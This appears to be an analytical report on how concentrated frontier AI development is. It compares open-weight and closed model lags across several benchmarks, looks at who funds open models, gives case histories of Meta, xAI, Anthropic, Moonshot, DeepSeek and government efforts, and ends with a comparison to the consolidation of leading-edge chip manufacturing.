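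The leading group has not shrunk since 2023, when OpenAI was alone at the top for a year. Three companies shared the lead over the next two years. Since Google held first place with Gemini 3 Pro, only Anthropic and OpenAI have led the 2026 rankings. The group may be starting to narrow, or Google may just be between releases. A reasonable count for late 2026 is two or three developers at the frontier and about four more close behind, at least two of them Chinese. So far, the number of companies near the top has grown as costs have risen, although most of the newer ones have yet to lead.

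Rankings of public models understate Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead if the two companies keep their best models internal for longer than their rivals do. Both have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones, and Parekh notes that some of their employees fear what those models can do.

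## Open-weight models and how far they offset concentration

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private, but other developers publish theirs and can't take a model back once people have downloaded it. If the best open-weight models are close to the frontier, the leading developers have less power over AI users. Estimates of this gap vary with the test. Even a model very close to the frontier doesn't give its users the means to build the next frontier model.

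### How researchers measure the lag

The lag between open-weight and closed models is usually measured backwards from an open-weight model's release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the time between the day a developer published a model's weights and the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

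| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, and the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

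Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights and has grown by a day every day since, so the release-day figure is the lowest. If open-weight developers trailed the leaders by 64 days at each major release, and released every four months, their average lag would be about four months.

Epoch AI directly measured the average lag between open-weight and closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the test results many times and recalculated both scores. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months by this test, and six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to exceed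 the closed model's.

Six months is probably more accurate. The average gap was 8 points, or roughly seven months of progress at the index's recent rate of about 14 points a year. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain of about the same size.

### Why the estimates disagree

In 2023, open-weight models were far behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis averaged results on four tests for each period and scaled the best result to 100. On this scale, Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open-weight models closed the gap only a year later, with Llama 3.1 405B.

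It is less clear when open-weight models caught up with GPT-4o, a later and stronger OpenAI model. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 starts from 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, so Meta had matched it by July on the index Raschka used. On SemiAnalysis's tests, no open-weight model matched it until DeepSeek-V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another Artificial Analysis index and puts DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old by then. Estimates of the lag in the second half of 2024 therefore range from about two months to almost ten.

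Sources also disagree about the trend since then. The tracker shows the lag shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *Kimi K3*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, estimates that it fell from 6–9 months to 3–5. Epoch AI's figures instead show a slight increase, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that among closed models, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, and that the leaders had since reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

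The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber skills separately. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another long lag, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

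Developers can also optimize models for particular tests. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models tend to do worse relative to closed ones on private questions than on public ones, probably because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. That trial was too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

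A single model can seem ahead, level or behind, depending on which results one picks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) finds that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, and lost or tied on the other 23. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

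Nearly all the estimates since mid-2024 put open-weight models two to ten months behind the frontier. They don't support Grogan's claim that open-weight models have reached the frontier, or the claim that the leaders are steadily pulling away.

### Models the leaders keep to themselves

These measures all exclude models that the leading developers have not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who describe the two companies' internal models as far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that employees are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use.

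The sources do not quantify the private lead, which may vary a great deal. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that between two of its earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data.

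The full lag is the measured lag plus any time the leading developer had the model privately before release. If Anthropic had used a model internally for two months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matched it 64 days after release would be about four months behind. Open-weight developers also have private models, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 12 days after it began selling access on 23 October.

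If the leading developers stopped releasing frontier models, open-weight models would soon overtake the last public closed model. The lag as usually measured would then fall to zero, even though the actual gap might be growing.

### Who pays for open-weight models

One common reason to fund a model that anyone can copy for free is that the developer sells something else that becomes more valuable when AI is cheap. Economists call two products complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers raise demand for ink. A company can profit by giving away a complement of its main product.

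Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when customers can run its free Nemotron models on their own hardware. Amazon and Alibaba rent out computing power, and a customer who downloads Ergo or one of Alibaba's Qwen models needs somewhere to run it.

Meta's reasons are less direct because it earns most of its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, three days after a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that Meta earns nothing directly from either model and that the free one may satisfy many of the buyers Meta would need for the closed one.

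Moonshot and DeepSeek have no large cloud or chip business to support. DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer, and Moonshot sells access to the same models it gives away. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) suggests that China may be deliberately turning the product that much of the American market is betting on into a cheap commodity, or that its developers may publish good models simply because that brings them users and prestige. The second explanation is enough to account for the releases. Publishing the weights also helps them win foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers.

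The sums spent on open-weight models are still modest by the leaders' standards. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7×10^24 FLOP to train, about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. At the same cost per FLOP as V3, the final run would have cost about $16 million. Even if experiments and failed attempts cost several times more, a large company could treat the total as a marketing expense, but not if open-weight models had to match a leader's annual budget of billions of dollars.

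### Developers that stopped sharing their best models

Developers that release model weights for business reasons can stop when their strategy changes, and several have cut back. The Chinese start-up 01.AI published the weights of Yi-34B in November 2023 but offered its next large model, Yi-Large, only through paid access. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 but kept Qwen3-Max closed that September and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed in 2026, though it continued to publish other models.

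Meta's change of course mattered more, because its Llama models had been the main American open-weight series. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The following April, Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, while the best open-weight model with a score that month, Kimi K2.6, had 151.6. The best closed model had 159.4, so releasing Muse Spark's weights would have cut the gap from about 8 points to 4. These scores have margins of error of several points, but Meta's decision probably made open-weight models appear much further behind.

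Muse Spark Open followed six months later, when Meta had a better model to sell. OpenAI similarly published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released the closed GPT-5, which scored about 9 points higher. A company that publishes only its second-best model keeps its lead, even if the licence is generous.

Moonshot, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions. Epoch AI lists its first Kimi K2 models as open for restricted use, and K2.5 and K2.6 as open for unrestricted use. As long as one capable developer releases the weights of its best models, open-weight models will stay on the market even if other developers close theirs. But the supply then depends on very few companies, and their models may be expensive to replace. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which would make replacing it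 expensive.

### What downloaded weights provide

A company that has a model's weights can keep using the model after its developer changes the price or terms, or goes out of business. Grogan considers this especially valuable to governments, which would no longer depend on a supplier's policies. Researchers can examine the model's inner workings, and anyone can train it further for a particular job. But people can also remove its safeguards, which makes misuse harder to prevent.

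Further training can improve a model broadly as well as adapt it to a niche. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Once Moonshot had published K3's weights, another company could in principle have made similar improvements without paying for the original pre-training. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that adding reinforcement learning and distillation to an open model can reproduce the previous frontier for about a fortieth of the $1.5 billion cost it estimates for a frontier run in 2026. That is still around $40 million, and the developer then has to wait for someone else to publish a better model to start from.

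Running a large model also costs money. Matsuoka calculates that a 744-billion-parameter model like GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory for its weights, at one byte per parameter. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs about ten of them, not counting the memory used by each conversation. By the same calculation, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 38 H100s, which would cost more than $1 million at $30,000 each.

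Compression considerably reduces the hardware needed to run an open-weight model. Patience reports that Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studios, which are powerful desktop computers. But serving thousands of customers is very different from answering one person's queries on a desktop. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of generating a million tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending mainly on how busy the machines were. A hospital or small firm whose machines sit idle most of the day could pay more to run a free model than to buy access to a closed one. Most customers will therefore pay a hosting company, which leaves the owners of large data centres in a strong position.

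### Does openness leave concentration intact?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* that the industry remains largely concentrated even when models are open. They accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But a newcomer competing with the leaders still needs computing power, data, the labour to prepare that data, and a way to reach customers, and a few large companies control most of these. Openness can even strengthen those companies, because outside developers improve their software for free, and work built with a tool such as PyTorch, which Meta created, fits easily into Meta's own systems.

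Their argument holds up well for frontier development, because downloading a model's weights does not give a company a million chips. Closed developers may also learn more from their customers, since a company that publishes weights does not see how people use the downloaded copies. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning on users' feedback could give closed models a lasting advantage, and treats the long-run gap between open and closed models as a question of economics more than ability.

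The argument has held up less well on the question of who benefits. In 2024 Meta was the most prominent publisher of large open-weight models. Two years later a Chinese start-up had the best one, and several others were close behind. Open weights gave smaller developers a way to win users and published work to learn from, though they did not pay for the developers' computing power. Interconnects describes the adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated", with users gathering around a few models.

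The best reply to Widder and colleagues concerns prices. A customer who can run an open-weight model has an alternative to the leaders, which limits what they can charge:

highest price a leader can charge ≈ cost of using the open model + value of the leader's extra quality

Suppose an open-weight model can do a task for $1, and a customer would pay 50 cents more for the leader's better result. The leader can charge this customer at most $1.50, even if the customer never switches. Patience similarly argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. ChinaTechNews' *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) concludes that cheap models just behind the leaders could make frontier AI a low-margin business, despite the high cost of entry.

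In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. One investor expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries. Their share of revenue would be smaller, since the remaining queries would be the difficult ones, for which customers pay most.

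Near the frontier, the price ceiling set by open-weight models is much higher. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison notes that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. Other companies can now host Kimi and undercut Moonshot, but they still have to pay for chips. Customers have also kept paying for the best models. In the quarter that began with Kimi K3's release in July, Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion, according to Patience. Growth had been about 147% the quarter before, so competition may have had some effect, though a company of that size would probably have slowed anyway.

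Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge, which protects customers but doesn't increase the number of leaders. It may even reduce that number by lowering the leaders' margins. The pressure is greatest on a developer whose closed model is only slightly better than the free one, because its customers have the least reason to pay extra. A developer well ahead of the open models can keep charging extra until they match the model it sells.

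## Case histories of companies and governments that spent heavily

Customers pay extra for a model that is clearly ahead, so companies with enough money have good reason to try to build one. Several companies and governments have tried. Some spent as much as the leaders and fell short, while others came close on much less, so their histories help show whether money is enough to catch up.

Meta's AI lab, Anthropic and xAI had similar amounts of computing power at the end of 2024, but this did not keep their models close together. Within two years, Anthropic had the top-ranked model, Meta had rebuilt its AI work from scratch, and xAI was renting a whole data centre to Anthropic.

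### Meta's second attempt

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. The Decoder reports that its two versions scored 18 and 13 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Some people inside Meta accused the company of manipulating benchmark results. Fortune (2026) quotes a former Meta AI executive denying that the company had trained the models on test questions.

Meta then moved its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Kahn (2026) reports that the company spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the unit. Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers very large pay packages. Techpoint Africa puts the cost of the rebuild at $14.3 billion, but that figure excludes the researchers' pay and the chips. It is the amount Meta paid in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a training-data company whose founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer.

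The chips and data centres cost far more. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports capital spending of $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and a forecast of $135–145 billion for the whole year. The top of that range is about double the 2025 figure and would bring Meta's two-year total to roughly $210 billion. Meta uses much of this equipment to select posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that the split between those systems and frontier AI was about even in mid-2025, before Meta shifted its priorities towards frontier AI. Half of the two-year total would exceed $100 billion.

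The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, after Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the two leaders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57. According to VentureBeat, Meta says Muse Spark reasons as well as Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two Llama 4 versions, with less than a tenth of the compute. If that is right, Llama 4's main problem was how Meta used its chips rather than a shortage of them.

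### Is Muse Wonder at the frontier?

Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the models were the product of a 14-month overhaul and were trained at Prometheus, a data centre with about a gigawatt of power. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", and Patience placed it alongside the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

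Early outside reactions were favourable. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Artificial Analysis found a substantial improvement over Meta's earlier models, and that another testing company, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. Both findings could be true of a model that is behind the leaders overall.

Broader results from the following weeks suggest that Meta is behind. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Muse Wonder 44, which is two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and closer to the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small and cheap model, than to Opus 5.5.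 Muse Wonder Full beat every other model on GDP.pdf, one of the index's three tests of knowledge work. Its overall score can't be above 50, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50.

Meta's Muse Wonder is expensive for its score. It costs $6.95 per task on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points more for $1.27. Meta does better among the cheapest models, where its Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5 for about a third of the cost.

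Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index after April, so Meta's 14-point gap to Opus 5.5 is not directly comparable with Muse Spark's 5-point gap that month, and Meta may not have lost ground since. The same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 when the tests changed. Meta had certainly closed most of the gap it had with Llama 4, while the leaders were also improving. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index usually rises by about 16 points in 14 months, so Meta had to gain that much on top of its original deficit to draw level.

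Meta has reported some evidence of the benefits of a larger training run. Its researchers compared Muse Wonder Full with the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks they had targeted in post-training and on tasks they had not. At the same score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. Independent testers have not repeated the comparison, but if it holds, it would explain why a developer can't replace all of its pretraining budget with careful post-training.

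### xAI and the Colossus rental

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and raised about $22 billion in equity and debt between early 2024 and mid-2025. Its main advantage was speed. By its own account, it built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days and doubled the number of chips in another three months. In July 2025, about two years after the company's launch, Artificial Analysis ranked its Grok 4 first among all models. No other newcomer in this period reached the top of a major index so quickly.

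xAI did not stay there. By September 2026 it was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, and its new parent company, SpaceX, was renting Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the terms from SpaceX's filing. The agreement runs until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

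At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that this is well above the usual price. If the payment covered only the 280,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1, each would cost about $6 an hour, three times the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for its chips in 2024. The premium is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the payment also covers a share of Colossus 2 and the market price of chip-hours rose by about 30% in 2026, but it may still be large.

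The rental was probably very profitable for SpaceX, though less so than one report suggests. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculates that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month, based on a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first parts of Colossus 2, which appeared in an early draft of the filing. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $38 million per megawatt, so the draft figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, it would take about seven months of rent to pay off the chips in Colossus 1 alone.

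Despite the deal, SpaceX still appears to be trying to compete at the frontier. It plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what xAI had in total at the end of 2025, and the rent helps to pay for the expansion. SpaceX can also take the capacity back at short notice, which Google reportedly cannot do with the chips it promised to Anthropic. But if SpaceX had expected to build the best model with those chips in 2026, it would have had little reason to rent them to a rival. The deal moved scarce computing capacity from a developer that had built it very quickly to one that could earn more from it.

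### Anthropic, with less than OpenAI

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer catching up with a richer one. An internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre power, a little over 70% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. The gap in spending was wider, with Anthropic spending just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. That gap may have narrowed late in 2025, which would explain how Anthropic finished the year with so much capacity.

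By October 2026 Anthropic's best public model was one point ahead of OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index. A developer can evidently match the biggest spender on a much smaller budget. But 40% of OpenAI's bill in 2025 was still between $6 billion and $7 billion, which very few other organisations were spending on AI models. Anthropic also started with expertise that is hard to buy. Its founders had worked on GPT-3 before leaving OpenAI in 2021, so they already knew how to build the best language models of the time. They still needed about three years to take the lead for the first time, with Claude 3 Opus.

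### Rich companies that mostly paid someone else

Amazon and Microsoft own far more chips than Anthropic rents. Neither has developed a leading model of its own, but both have put much of their money into other companies' models. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and built it a campus in Indiana that held about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, under an agreement that until October 2025 restricted it from pursuing human-level AI on its own.

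Microsoft's more recent products also suggest different priorities. Patience describes a new chip for running models, Maia 300, and a small model that routes each request to a larger one. Both reduce the cost of serving customers and make Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia and OpenAI, but neither requires Microsoft to have its own frontier model. Nobody outside these companies knows how much computing power their own labs have. Epoch AI thinks they could have a lot, in which case the companies would be better evidence that money isn't enough to reach the frontier.

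Apple could afford to spend heavily on frontier AI but decided that renting another company's model was the better deal. Its capital spending in the 2025 financial year was about $13 billion, less than a fifth of Meta's. It delayed a promised AI upgrade to its assistant Siri, and in July 2025 the head of its model team left for Meta, for a package that the press reported was worth more than $200 million. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini.

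Two start-ups had some of the field's most experienced people but far less money than frontier developers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and raised about $3 billion within a year. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab and raised $2 billion in July 2025. These were huge sums for new companies, but at the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026, $3 billion would last about four weeks. By the end of 2025, Safe Superintelligence had chosen not to release a model, and Thinking Machines was selling a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. These results are little evidence of what a team like Sutskever's could do with a frontier developer's budget.

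### Strong models under chip restrictions

DeepSeek and Moonshot had less money than the American leaders and could not freely buy the best chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The American government banned sales of H800s to China in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

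Moonshot raised about $1 billion in early 2024 in a round led by Alibaba. By October 2026, its Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Muse Wonder on the new Artificial Analysis index and ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on computer tasks done by typing commands. It was far behind on other tests, scoring 34% on difficult command-line science tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and 37% on a selection of very hard exam questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's best model scored 32 on the overall index, 26 points behind the leader.

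Both companies also benefited from others' spending, because they could read published research and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, train on Claude's answers. Moonshot is therefore good evidence that a modest budget can match what Meta achieved with an enormous one, at least on average scores. Neither company has shown that a modest budget is enough to reach a new level of capability before anyone else.

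### Government programmes

The United Arab Emirates made an early and serious attempt. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre that the government of Abu Dhabi funds, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its training compute was:

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8×10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 fifteen months after Falcon 180B, using slightly less compute (about 3.3×10^24 FLOP). V3 was better than the original GPT-4, while Falcon 180B's developers placed their model somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Progress available to all developers over those fifteen months explains some of the difference, and DeepSeek's better design and data probably explain much of the rest.

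Since then the Emirates have put more effort into hosting and financing other countries' developers. Their state-backed investment company MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and in May 2025 the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use. The country has capital, land and energy, but it needs American permission to import the chips. The data centre will give it influence and computing power without giving it a frontier developer.

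The European Union has a smaller programme despite its larger economy. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). At $1.15 to the euro, that is about $35 billion, the amount Meta invested in the third quarter of 2026. Gerut cites a forecast of $790 billion in capital spending across the technology industry that year.

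At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, Europe's €30 billion would buy about 0.9 gigawatts, less than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If that were divided equally among the seven sites, each would have about 130 megawatts, roughly an eighth of the power at Prometheus. Each site could train good models and serve universities and companies, but a frontier run would require most of the sites working together and a developer able to use them. Seven separate sites are a poor way to spend the money if the aim is to reach the frontier, but they make more sense as a way to share computing power among many users.

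### The cases side by side

The table below compares five developers. The scores are from the October 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, where the highest score was 58.

| Developer | Money | Computing power, end of 2025 | Time taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 | 1.2 million H100-equivalents | 3 years from founding to first lead | 58 |
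| Meta | about $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, for all purposes | 1.0 million | 14 months from overhaul to Muse Wonder | 44, or at most 50 for Muse Wonder Full |
| xAI | about $22 billion raised by mid-2025 | 0.6 million | 2 years from launch to Grok 4 | at most 50 |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion raised in early 2024 | undisclosed | 3 years from founding to Kimi K3 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | $5.6 million for V3's final run; total undisclosed | undisclosed | under 2 years from founding to V3 | 32 |

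The amounts in the second column cannot be made fully comparable, because the companies disclose different things. But the differences in spending are so large that the main result still holds. Meta spent many times more than Anthropic and has a weaker model, while every company that has held first place has spent billions. On this evidence, reaching the frontier requires a very large budget, but such a budget does not guarantee success.

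The claim that heavy spending is necessary should be treated with some caution, because it rests on about a dozen cases, all well known because they succeeded, failed publicly or spent a great deal. The table would omit a developer that spent $5 billion and quietly gave up, or one that is about to succeed on a small budget. The conclusions also depend on the date of the comparison. In July 2025, xAI would have looked like proof that money and speed are enough, with Meta as an apparent counterexample. Success also attracts money. Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion a year to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it then bought far more computing power, so its large budget is partly a result of having good models.

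### What the money had to buy

Of the things a company may lack, staff are the easiest to buy, at least for a while. Meta hired a new team within months, and even $14.3 billion is only about a tenth of its capital spending for 2026. But rivals can hire people away. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI the following January, and half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. Few people have led a frontier training run, and a company that hires one usually takes them from a competitor, so a dozen rich companies could not all have followed Meta's strategy at the same time.

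Hired researchers bring some of the accumulated methods with them, but putting those methods into practice takes time. Meta could pay researchers who knew how to train a better model than Llama 4, but it still needed nine months to rebuild its pretraining and several more to train a larger model. Spending more might have shortened this a little, but it could not have fully replaced the experience of the previous three years, and the leading developers kept advancing in the meantime.

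Developers with enough money can readily get chips in the United States. Anthropic, for example, rented a whole data centre, Colossus 1, in a single agreement. Chinese companies and the Emirates face legal limits on getting chips that a larger budget doesn't remove, although Chinese developers have partly made up for them with efficient designs.

Power is slower to obtain. xAI avoided the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines beside its data centre, over the objections of residents and environmental groups. Microsoft was due to rent about 23,000 of Nvidia's newest chips from early 2027 at the British company Nscale's site in Essex. The local network operator has reportedly told Nscale that the site may not get a grid connection until the 2030s, and Microsoft has withdrawn. Anthropic's purchase from SpaceX also let it avoid waiting for power.

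Revenue determines how long a developer can sustain this spending. Advertising brought in most of Meta's $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, but the company invested so heavily that its free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. Anthropic now covers much of its spending from revenue, with an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the same quarter, though two customers provided around a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year. A newcomer has neither source of income and has to rely on investors and lenders. Patience observes that in October 2026, as interest rates rose, lenders still financed data centres that had a creditworthy customer under contract, but the Australian operator Firmus, which had $51 million of revenue and ambitious growth targets, had to cancel its stock-market listing.

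## The comparison with leading-edge chip manufacturing

The cost of staying at the leading edge has been rising for much longer in chipmaking than in AI, and most chipmakers eventually stopped paying it. The number of companies able to make the most advanced chips fell from about 20 in the early 2000s to two or three now. If rising costs caused this decline, they might also reduce the number of frontier AI developers, but that depends on how similar the two industries are.

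A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and name it after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. *The Node Is Nonsense* cites an Intel veteran's view that by 2011 these names no longer matched any dimension on the chip. Wong and Plummer, in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, add that one company's nodes can't be compared directly with another's. Counts of companies by node are therefore approximate.

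### From about twenty companies to three

According to the consulting firm IBS, cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundry Wars Begin* (2021), 18 companies had 130 nm fabs in 2001. Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) gives 25 companies at the leading edge in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016. The Next Platform reports the same two figures from an Intel executive, who added that half of the 25 were gone by 2012. The matching figures may come from the same source, so they aren't necessarily independent evidence.

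| Period | Newest process | Companies at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 nm | 18 |
| 2002–2003 | 130 nm | 25, by a different count |
| 2012 | 22 nm | about 12 |
| 2014–2016 | 14–16 nm | 4 (Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries) |
| 2019 | 7 nm, or Intel's equivalent | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) |
| 2021 | 5 nm | 2 (TSMC, Samsung) |
| 2026 | 2 nm | 3 competing (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) |

*From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?*, by Yeung, Huang and Xing, puts the price of a leading-edge fab at about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s. That is growth of about 12% a year, close to the 11% that Thompson and Spanuth report. It is slower than the doubling every four years that chipmakers joke about, which would have raised the price to about $200 billion by 2023.

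Texas Instruments was one of the first large companies to stop. In 2007 it announced that it would develop no new process after 45 nm and would rely on TSMC and UMC, two Taiwanese foundries, which make chips that other companies design. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, had spun off all its chip factories, or fabs, by 2009, which Yeung and colleagues credit with saving it from bankruptcy. Its co-founder Jerry Sanders had said in 1991 that "real men have fabs". IBM lost $700 million on its two main fabs in 2013 and 2014. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), it then paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its fabs.

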